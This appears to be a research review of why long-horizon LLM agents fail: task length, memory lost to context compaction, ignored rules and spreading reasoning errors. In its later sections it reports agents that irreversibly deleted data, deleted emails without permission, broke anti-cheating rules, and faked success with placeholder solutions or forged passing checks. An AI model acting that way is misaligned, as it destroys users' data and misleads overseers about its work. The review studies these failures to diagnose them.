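In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the mix of failures shifts as tasks get longer, with planning and memory failures becoming dominant. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They start with short tasks they have checked an agent can solve, then lengthen them by inserting steps the agent can't skip or by joining several tasks together. Each longer set contains all the tasks in the shorter one, plus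 some that take more steps. This keeps the type of task the same but doesn't guarantee that the added steps are as easy as the original ones.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both now old models, and collected 3,132 trajectories, of which 1,995 were failures. Success fell with task length in every domain, often abruptly. With the robot arms, the GPT-5 agent succeeded on 92.6% of the shortest tasks, then on 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. If every added subtask were as easy as the shortest task, it would take about 12 of them for compounding alone to reduce success to 40.7%, and about 34 to reduce it to 7.4%. Wang and colleagues report that robot performance fell steeply after minimal extensions, so compounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The added subtasks could be harder, or the earlier ones could have interfered with them, but HORIZON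 has no checkpoint runs that would distinguish these possibilities.

An LLM judge sorted the failed runs into seven categories:

- environment: the agent misses or mishandles a change in its surroundings;
- instruction: it misunderstands the request, or the request is unclear;
- false assumption: it treats a guess as a fact;
- planning error: it chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order;
- catastrophic forgetting: it ignores a constraint that is still in its context;
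- history error accumulation: it builds on an earlier mistake;
- memory limitation: the information it needs is no longer in its context.

Wang and colleagues checked the judge on only 40 trajectories, about 2% of the number of failures it had to label. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.84 between the judge and one human expert, and 0.61 between two experts.

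The published results do not show the claimed shift. The paper plots success against task length, but it breaks down failure categories only by domain, by model, and by the two together, not by task length.

The causes of failure differ greatly between domains. Planning errors make up 94.9% of the failures with robot arms, 79.3% with databases and 74.9% on websites, but only 36.7% with operating-system commands, where misread instructions and trouble with the environment are also common. The causes also differ between models, with memory limitation accounting for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. The category for building on an earlier mistake, which one would expect to become more common as tasks get longer, appears in only 0.1% of operating-system failures and in no other domain.

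The breakdowns are also inconsistent. One chart shows forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together causing 27.5% of failures, but the appendix gives 20.8% for one model and 6.6% for the other, and no average of the two reaches 27.5%. Agents may still fail in different ways on longer tasks, but testing this would require publishing the same failure labels by task length within each domain.

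### Rankings and added memory on longer tasks

Length can also change which model looks best. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler harness, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

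Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B passed nearly the same share of short tasks (75.8% and 74.7%), but on the longest tasks Llama passed 54.5% and Qwen only 34.3%. Someone using the short-task scores to choose a model for long tasks would have had no reason to prefer Llama.

Khanal and colleagues put more weight on another change, GLM-4.5 Air's fall from first place on short tasks (94.9%) to fourth on the longest (66.7%). But its lead on short tasks was within the margin of error, and a second table in the paper lists its short-task score as 91%, which would have put it fourth from the start. Its success rate did drop on longer tasks, but it is doubtful that it started in first place.

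Human working time is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25. This may be why document processing scores hardly fell as tasks got longer. On a partial-credit scale from 0 to 1, the average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average document score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

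The paper also reports that success falls faster than compounding predicts, citing two models, and takes this as a sign that one mistake makes the next more likely. For Qwen3 30B, it treats a long task, which takes a person between 30 minutes and two hours, as equivalent to about four short ones. The model's 75.8% success rate on short tasks therefore predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long ones, but it achieved 22.2%. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air fall below the prediction, GLM by about two points. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model succeeds more than twice as often as predicted.

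That doesn't rule out a shortfall either. Raising an average success rate to the fourth power makes the prediction too low when some tasks are much easier than others. The short tasks also were not stages of the long ones. Without checkpoints inside the long tasks, we can't tell from these runs whether success fell faster than compounding would predict.

The second harness gave each agent a notepad for saving notes at any point, and added all the agent's notes to every later prompt. On the two longest groups of tasks, no model gained from the notepad. Four models lost between 0.06 and 0.14 on the partial-credit scale, with Kimi K2.5 dropping from 0.85 to 0.71, and the other six changed by 0.03 or less.

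Khanal and colleagues blame the notepad's overhead, because saving a note uses one of the agent's limited steps and a growing notepad takes up space in the context. Notes repeated in every prompt also count against each run's budget of 120,000 input tokens. The result is evidence against this simple notepad under these limits, but a harness that kept only the few exact figures a decision needs might do better.

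## Memory loss: facts and rules that drop out of the agent's context

In run 1 of the loan example, the applicant's exact income dropped out of the agent's context, so the agent approved a loan it should have refused. An agent can lose a fact when the harness cuts off the old text that contains it, a summary omits it or states it imprecisely, or a search of stored notes fails to return it. An agent can also ignore a fact that is still in its context.

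### Cut off, summarized away or not found

The simplest way to handle a full context is truncation, which deletes the oldest text, so a rule stated at the start of a job is among the first things lost. It may be lost sooner than the advertised context window suggests. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *Ghost in the Context* that instructions, tool descriptions and the space reserved for the answer use up part of the window. If these take 28,000 tokens of a 128,000-token window, the case file and the agent's own work share the remaining 100,000.

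A summary can omit a fact or make it vaguer, as when an income of $142,000 became "above the minimum". Vagueness is harder to detect than omission because the summary still mentions income. Rules can also become vaguer, which Santos-Grueiro calls semantic weakening. If "refuse when debt payments exceed 43% of income" becomes "check that debts are affordable", an agent can follow the summary and still approve a loan the lender forbids. A summary can also keep a rule word for word but attach it to the wrong thing, such as another applicant's file.

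Harnesses that store notes outside the prompt depend on a search to retrieve the right ones. In one example from *MemFail* (2026), the system had learned that a woman named Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The search returned a note saying that she writes "only during certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write from a distant coastal resort, the model answered "maybe", but the correct answer was no. *MemAudit* (2026) also found that evidence was often in the store but the system's normal search could not reach it. *MemTrace* (2026) separates these failed searches from cases where the system never saved the fact, damaged it in a later update or deleted it.

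*WhenLoss* (Yu, Lin and Wu, 2026) tests whether a memory system loses facts when it stores them or fails to find them later. It used 500 questions about chat histories that averaged 121,000 tokens. Each memory system could store only 5,000 tokens. The same model answered first from the exact passages that held the answer, then from everything in the store, and then from only what the search returned. A drop between the first two scores points to a loss when the system wrote its notes, and a drop between the last two points to a failure in the search.

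| Memory system | Exact passages | Whole store | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the most recent text, unsummarized | 53% | 22% | 18% |
| Saves evidence for questions it expects | 53% | 49% | 42% |

The system that kept only recent text lost 31 points in writing to memory and 4 in searching it, so a better search could have recovered very little. The other system, designed by Yu and colleagues, has a model guess what a user might ask later and save the supporting evidence. It lost only 4 points in writing and 7 in searching. Even with the exact passages, almost half of the model's answers were marked wrong. The scoring required an exact match, so some of these were probably acceptable answers in different words.

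### In the context but ignored

Agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models read eight formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session. The conversations were far too short to fill the context window. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 20% at turn 25, though it included a required incident number every time.

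The results are less uniform than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. Mistral followed its ban on the word "however" at least 90% of the time in the same sessions, and Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. A model may also copy bullet points from its own earlier replies. Nobody has shown that a ban on approving certain loans would fade the way a ban on bullet points does.

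Evidence from office work is closer to that case. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks they could not complete without breaking a rule in an internal document. When the harness also pressed the agents to finish, 98.3% of the violations came in runs where a tool had displayed the rule before the agent began using its work tools. An LLM judge examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting, which suggests that the rule had not dropped out of its context.

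Memory systems that search stored notes show the same problem. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of the errors in three such systems came after the search had returned the note the agent needed. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that failures shifted from missing notes to unused ones as memory systems improved, though missing notes remained the largest category even for strong systems. These shares depend on the definition of an unused note. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) attributes an error to the model whenever the search returned at least one relevant note, but one note may not be enough to answer the question.

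Retrieving more notes from memory doesn't guarantee better work. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) compared three memory systems on 40 shopping tasks, each with six steps that depended on earlier choices. Without memory, models completed 23.8% of the steps. Two of the systems raised this to about 31%, but hardly any run completed all six steps. The third system, Acontext, returned the most notes but improved completion the least, and its answers shared the fewest words with the notes it returned. Word overlap is only a rough measure of whether an agent used its notes, since it can apply a price limit without repeating it.

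A test that checks only whether a fact is still in the agent's context can't detect that the agent ignored it. The evaluator has to keep the fact in the prompt and examine what the agent does with it. Larger context windows, fuller summaries and better searches won't fix the problem. One possible remedy is to state the rule where the agent gives it more weight. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents under pressure to finish broke 43.6% of rules that were in a document but only 8.5% of the same rules when the user stated them in the task. Another is to have a program outside the model enforce the rule when the agent acts, as Santos-Grueiro recommends. For the loan, the program could calculate the debt-to-income ratio and block approval if it exceeds 43%.

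### Steady scores after repeated compaction

The most detailed study of summaries in long agent runs found that they had little effect on the benchmark scores of two leading models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models in one harness, OpenCode, on selected tasks from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from the documentation and a working copy whose code it can't read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model by further training.

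One experiment varied the compaction threshold, the number of tokens the context reaches before the harness compacts it, from 160,000 to 380,000. A lower threshold means more compactions and more chances to lose information. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same across the range. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a window of the same size but rarely used enough of it to trigger compaction, so its results are weak evidence of the threshold's effect. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat.

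At the 160,000-token threshold, the team also compared five compaction methods:

- the model summarizes its own work, which is the default;
- the harness also deletes old tool results;
- the harness also saves the full history to a file that the agent can open later;
- the harness removes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary;
- a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

No method clearly beat the default. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did using the smaller model's summaries. Neither change clearly affected Claude Opus 4.6. Saving the full history did not help, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works for one model will work for another.

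The steady scores don't rule out a modest effect of compaction. Each task had only two runs per setting, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission, which were common on two of the benchmarks.

### Rules that disappear while the work continues

The ProgramBench instructions contain three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program's code or binary into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The agent reads these rules once, in the first message, so after a compaction it has them only if the summary includes them. The default summary prompt includes an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

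The summaries left many of them out anyway. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Salle and colleagues explain that each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that drops out cannot return. Part of the rise may also come from the mix of models in the average. The GPT models dropped more rules than Claude and compacted more often, so they supply more of the later summaries.

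| Model | Compactions per run at 160,000 tokens | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 2.73 | 80% |

An LLM judge decided whether each summary stated each rule. One of the researchers labeled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.96 depending on the rule. In most disagreements, the judge counted a rule as kept and the researcher did not, so the true losses may be slightly larger than measured.

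The same pattern appears in real work. In 44 coding sessions between people and agents, the team identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of feature requests, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. A second judge model, from a different family, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19% but found the same contrast between the categories.

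Salle and colleagues argue that benchmark scores hold up despite this loss because the agent's work is saved on disk. After a compaction, an agent can reread its half-finished program to see what remains to be done, but it can't reread a rule that a user stated once in conversation. The researchers hypothesize that summaries omit such rules because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules.

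Much the same would happen with a loan application. An agent that loses the applicant's exact pay from its context can reopen the pay statement if it is still in a folder, provided the agent realizes it needs the figure. But the folder won't contain a supervisor's chat message saying that this applicant's bonus must not count as income. An evaluation that keeps every instruction in a permanent file may therefore overstate how well an agent performs when it receives instructions during the job.

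### Whether a lost rule becomes a broken rule

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. Salle and colleagues caution that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules could not have started it. Their breakdown supports this for Claude Opus 4.6, where 10 of the 12 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, but not for the two GPT models, where only 1 of 21 did. In 15 of those 21 runs, the first violation came after a summary that had omitted the relevant rule. However, these models' summaries omitted most rules, so the timing is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations.

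A fairer comparison counts violations between one compaction and the next, and excludes runs that had cheated before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). The rate was about twice as high when the rule had been dropped, but with so few violations the difference could easily be due to chance.

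Controlled experiments give a clearer answer because every trial tests the rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) built nine short office scenarios. Each gives the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then some harmless work, and then a request to do something the rule forbids. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials, compared with 47% when they had never received it. In 81 compacted trials, a panel of three LLM judges checked whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 trials where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it did not.

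Chen then removed and restored the rule by hand. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it, and 0% of the time when the rule was put back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so length is an unlikely cause of the violations, though 5,900 tokens is short for a mortgage file.

The violation rate depended heavily on how the harness shortened the context. Keeping only recent text led to violations in 38% of trials, and ordinary summaries led to violations in 26%. Keeping the oldest turn along with the recent ones led to none, because the oldest turn contained the rule. The rate also depended on where the rule came from. Compaction did not increase violations of rules in the system message, a set of standing instructions that many harnesses leave intact. It raised violations by 50 percentage points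 when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Repeating the compaction four times raised violations to 78%.

In another test, one model wrote the summary and another made the decision. Agents that used GLM's summaries broke the rule in 7–13% of trials, while those that used DeepSeek's broke it in 33–93%. Chen attributes the failures to the model that writes the summary rather than the one that acts on it. But the three agents that used DeepSeek's summaries had very different failure rates, so the acting model matters too.

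These rates don't predict how often a deployed agent will break a rule, since the scenarios use very short summaries and always end with a forbidden request. The effect also depends on the rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company policies but by only 6 for safety norms that models tend to follow without being told. A lender's 43% limit is closer to a company policy, because a model wouldn't learn this lender's exact cutoff from its general training.

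Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an agent that was told to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user gave permission. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not permit any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The message may explain some of that increase, since the agent received it only after compaction. A better comparison is between sessions where the compaction summary kept the instruction and sessions where it did not. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost (37%).

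When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The rest of the summary may have contributed, because in at least one session it had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. Restoring a lost rule may not be enough if the summary has also changed the goal.

In a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations, and the compaction methods kept only 17% of them. With 126 real constraints from software bug reports, the best method kept 28.6%. Both figures are far below the 81% in the real coding sessions, probably in part because fairly small open-weight models wrote most of the summaries. Wang and colleagues also had a small model keep a separate list of the user's constraints, which the harness attached to each summary. This list contained over 90%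 of the constraints.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that summaries that keep the constraints do not raise violations. But losing a rule doesn't always lead to harm. Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe proposals in 90 controlled trials and concludes that a missing rule does not by itself show that an agent will act unsafely.

### What a memory test must record

A memory test must record whether each fact and rule that the correct decision depends on was in the context when the agent decided, and whether the agent used it. The trajectory alone may not show what was in the context, because it still contains details, such as an applicant's income, long after the agent has lost them. The harness therefore needs to save the exact prompt the model received when it decided. A program can search that prompt for an income figure such as $142,000, which should count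 as absent if the prompt contains only "above the minimum." A person or an LLM judge may have to check whether a reworded rule still forbids what the original did.

Use is harder to establish. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* wrote rules down and then broke them, so mentioning a rule doesn't show that it affected the decision. Obeying a rule doesn't prove it either, because the agent might have acted the same way without it. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

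(*c*ₐ − *c*₀) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀)

Here *c*ₐ is the share of cases in which the model complies after compaction, *c*₀ the share when it never received the rule, and *c*₁ the share when the rule appears right before the question. Suppose a model complies 50% of the time without the rule, 95% with the rule right before the question, and 59% after compaction. Its effective retention is (59 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 20%, much lower than the raw compliance rate of 59%.

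For a single loan, an evaluator can change the income in the saved prompt and ask for the decision again. At $200,000 a year instead of $142,000, the applicant's ratio would be 37.2%, and an agent that uses the income should no longer refuse because of the ratio. If the income was missing from the prompt, the evaluator can restore it and rerun the decision. Together, the records of presence and use separate three types of failure:

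| What happened | Exact income present? | Income used? | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: the summary says "above the minimum" | no | no | lost information |
| A variant of run 1: the agent has the figure but never calculates the ratio | yes | no | ignored information |
| Run 2: the agent divides monthly debt by yearly income | yes | yes | faulty reasoning |

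## Faulty reasoning: how a first mistake spreads

A reasoning failure occurs when an agent has the information it needs but chooses a plan that can't work or draws the wrong conclusion. For example, in run 2 of the loan example, the agent divided a monthly debt by a yearly income.

Suppose the agent in run 2 keeps working on the file. After miscalculating the ratio as 4.4%, it approves the loan, puts the applicant in the lowest risk class, offers the lowest interest rate and writes a letter mentioning the applicant's modest debts. These four steps would have been reasonable if the ratio were 4.4%, so correcting the division, the first mistake, would have prevented the later errors. An evaluator who counts every wrong step finds five errors, and a developer reading that count might start with how the agent sets interest rates instead of the division.

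In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang and colleagues describe how reasoning errors spread. The agent saves an early result, such as a table or a diagnosis, and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. The final output can then be internally consistent but wrong. In longer runs, agents also tend to patch the place where a problem shows up instead of rechecking the assumption behind it.

### Marking the first mistake in 2,518 runs

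*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied first mistakes in 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 were computer-use tasks at a command line, averaging 33 steps; 565 were repairs to real software, averaging 28 steps; and 102 were analyses of biological data, averaging 10 steps. Most of the runs came from models that are now old, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

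A step counted as an error only if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to something, not just read a file. The step had to be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. And it had to lead the agent away from any path that could still solve the task. The second condition means that steps are not judged in hindsight. Dividing a monthly figure by a yearly one is an error regardless of what happens next, but relying on a pay statement later found to be forged is not.

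Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained one and 0.73 on which step it occurred in. A third annotator settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. For the science runs, annotators also saw suggestions from an LLM judge. They were told to check these themselves, but seeing the same suggestions may have raised their agreement.

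The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators found a first mistake | 343 | 783 |
| Annotators found no single mistake | 804 | 588 |

The 343 solved runs show that annotators did not apply the third condition literally, since a step that closed off every path to a solution could not appear in a run that reached one. A bigger limitation is that 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, have no first mistake to find. Rahman and colleagues describe these as diffuse failures that build up over several weak decisions.

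### What starts a failure

An LLM judge then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs into a fixed list of 88 types, grouped into ten families. Ten of the types never occurred, leaving 78. The judge also marked each mistake as either a new error, called a root fault, or a consequence of an earlier one. These are the five largest families:

| Family | Example | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family |
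|---|---|---|---|
| Action | a command the system rejects | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | a strategy that can't reach the goal | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | a false assumption about the data | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | assuming a program is installed | 6.9% | 75% |
| Self-monitoring | seeing trouble but not changing course | 4.3% | 19% |

Faulty actions were the most common mistakes, but most resulted from earlier ones. Among first mistakes, planning and reasoning errors made up 46% and actions 24%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures start with reasoning and planning and that bad actions are mainly symptoms. This holds as a tendency, but about 1,100 of the 3,144 action mistakes (35%) were root faults, meaning no earlier mistake caused them. That is more than planning (about 770) or reasoning (about 520) produced alone, so a developer who fixed only the agent's planning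 and reasoning would leave many root faults in place.

Broad labels are more reliable than specific ones. When a second model sorted the same mistakes, it agreed fairly well with the first on the family of mistake (kappa 0.66), whether it was a root fault (0.64) and which third of the run it fell in (0.81). On the exact type, kappa was only 0.30. An evaluator can therefore report that an agent makes many reasoning errors, but cannot reliably tell whether they are false assumptions or invalid inferences.

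Memory faults made up only 1.2% of the mistakes, but this may be an undercount. The judge read full trajectories, not the context the agent had at each step, so it could misclassify a decision made without the income figure as bad reasoning.

### Recovering from a mistake

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, they never acknowledged the mistake in their reasoning, and in 72.6% they continued without correcting it, either taking new actions or declaring the task done. When agents noticed a mistake, it was usually because the environment returned an error message. Without a visible error, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

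Rahman and colleagues call the combination of not recovering, not noticing and carrying on the "failure signature" of long-horizon agents, but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of these runs.

The recovery rate also combines two domains with very different results. Agents repairing software solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a first mistake, although their reasoning showed no awareness of it in 76% of cases. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The overall rate of 30.5% is closer to the computer-use rate mainly because 829 of the 1,126 runs with a first mistake involved computer use.

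The team attributes the difference to feedback. In software repair, a failing test exposes an error even if the agent has overlooked it, and a passing test confirms the fix. Command-line tasks give less feedback of this kind. The difference persisted across the harnesses the team examined, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Loan decisions probably give even less feedback, because a bank's database records a bad approval the same way it records a good one.

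Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. In software repair, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In computer use, they recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they had not. This complicates the team's argument that reliability depends on catching the first mistake before it spreads. Alerting the agent at the right step may help little unless it also gets what it needs to correct the mistake, such as a test to run or a person to ask.

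### How strongly one error leads to another

In software repair, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, about 14 times as often. In computer use, the error rate was 5.3% after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one, about 11 times as high.

Part of that increase comes from pooling good runs with bad ones. Suppose half of all runs never go wrong, and every step in the other half has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Across all runs, a step would be wrong 9% of the time after a correct step and 20% after a wrong one, even though no error caused another. More than half of the real runs contained no wrong step, so this effect must be present, but it is too small to account for an 11-fold increase. The rest could come from errors causing further errors, or from difficult stretches of a task that produce several in a row.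 The judge's labels give some support to errors causing further errors, since the share of mistakes that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

The first mistake can come early in a run or past its midpoint. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. The first mistake also came early in the failed computer-use runs, at a median of step 7 in runs with a median length of 24 steps. In the failed software runs, it came at a median of step 14 in runs with a median length of 23, so agents often worked correctly for more than half of the run.

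Rahman and colleagues also report that about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct, which they call silent failure. About half of that figure follows from the definition, because a failed run with no marked mistake must end on a step marked correct. The figure is still a reason not to judge a run by its last few steps.

### Destroyed data in solved runs

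The team separately searched all the runs, including the solved ones, for unsafe actions. Its main judge found 65, among them 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent did not acknowledge any risk. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

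Few solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action. The count ranged from 3 to 14 depending on the judge, or roughly 0.3% to 1.2%. The audit also found agents that faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic test could expose them.

Of the 65 unsafe actions, 54% occurred at steps the annotators had marked correct. A step counts as an error only if it leads the agent away from solving its own task, and deleting somebody else's data need not do that. Even a perfect record of reasoning mistakes would therefore leave out many harmful actions.

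### Finding the first mistake automatically

People can't read every step of every run, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether six leading models could find the first wrong step. They used 1,423 of the runs to build a benchmark for this, called TRAVERSE. The table shows the share of failed runs in which each model identified exactly the right step.

| Judge | Software | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
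| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

No judge identified the right step in a third of failed software or computer-use runs. Scores were higher in science, but the science runs were much shorter and only 38 of them failed. Judges were often close, with GPT-5.5 coming within three steps of the right one in 48.7% of failed software runs. Longer runs also made the task harder in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), where judges lost more accuracy on the longest quarter of runs when they had to find the first error than when they had to grade single steps.

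Rahman and colleagues say it is far easier to detect whether a run failed at all. They measure this with F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that failed with the share of failed runs that the judge flagged. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 for software, about 70%. But 306 of the 600 software runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored about 68%. In computer use, the best judge scored 88%, while flagging every run would have scored 86%. The judges clearly beat this strategy only in science, where the best score was 80% against 54%.

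The team then trained its own judge, Scout, from a model with only 4 billion parameters. Scout first learned from worked analyses of 1,904 labeled runs, then practiced on runs, earning a reward for matching the human labels. Most steps are correct, so a judge can usually be right by approving everything. To discourage this, the team based part of the reward for failed runs on the share of correct steps Scout approved multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught. A judge that approves everything catches no wrong steps, so it gets zero on this part of the reward.

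Scout found first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, including in science, which was absent from its training data. The team also used it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark has just 89 tasks, so the difference is seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate was 78.0%, only slightly above the 76.8% that Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved in a single attempt.

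### Early assumptions that persist

A first mistake can spread when an agent settles on an early assumption and stops testing it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this in-context locking in *UltraHorizon*, where agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, an agent moves around a grid of letters, and its score changes when it lands on one. The letter A adds 2 points when the agent's step count is divisible by 3 and otherwise subtracts 1. An agent that lands on A twice and loses a point each time may conclude that A always subtracts a point, and only further tests would correct this mistake.

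Agents often stopped too early or repeated themselves. In a simulated genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 crossed the same kinds of organism for dozens of steps and wrote nearly identical notes each time. The best of the five models, all now old, averaged 14.3 points, while the 33 human participants averaged 26.5.

The evidence that locking causes these failures is weaker. Luo and colleagues point out that one model's output became more predictable as runs went on, but this would also happen if the agent were learning the rules or filling in the same form repeatedly. They also report that GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% with one hidden rule to 5.6% with five, and attribute the drop to the longer horizon. Those percentages are shares of the available rules, so the agent found an average of 0.34 rules when there was one and 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five. It did not find more rules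 when more were available, but it did not get much worse at finding any.

*TuringSpace* (2026) traces the process more directly, using interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots. In the models whose full reasoning the researchers could read, a wrong belief formed in the first steps, and more than 80% of the reasoning was built on it. Even when a model worked out the correct solution, it usually returned to its first belief and sometimes made up evidence to support it.

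The results differ in mathematics. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models solve problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how often it ended in the same answer. Only 1–3% of wrong solutions were likely from the start to end in that wrong answer, though the figure was 12.4% for a model trained to reason at length. That model more often drifted gradually toward its wrong answer. Locking may therefore matter most when an agent has to interpret an uncertain situation, such as a loan file with conflicting documents.

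### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Faulty reasoning can also produce a correct result. If the agent in the loan example had calculated a ratio of 60% instead of 52.4%, it would still have refused the loan, and the check would have passed. The same error could reverse the decision for an applicant whose true ratio was 40%.

How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning depends on the models and on what counts as an error. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the correct answers from three small models, as judged by an automatic score with a fixed cutoff. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5% of solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the documents still reached the correct answer. The model had sometimes corrected itself and sometimes relied on outside knowledge that happened to be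 right.

Stronger models did much better when experts looked at what each error affected. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) covers 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult physics questions. Of the 154 that reached the correct answer, 24 contained an error, but only 2 had an error in the argument that supported the answer. In the other 22, the model had repaired the error or abandoned that line of work, the error concerned a side remark, or the answer did not depend on the faulty number. In one of the two serious cases, the model had to say whether fitting a mute to a violin would raise or lower a resonance frequency. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the *amplitude* would fall, and the frequency falls for a different reason.

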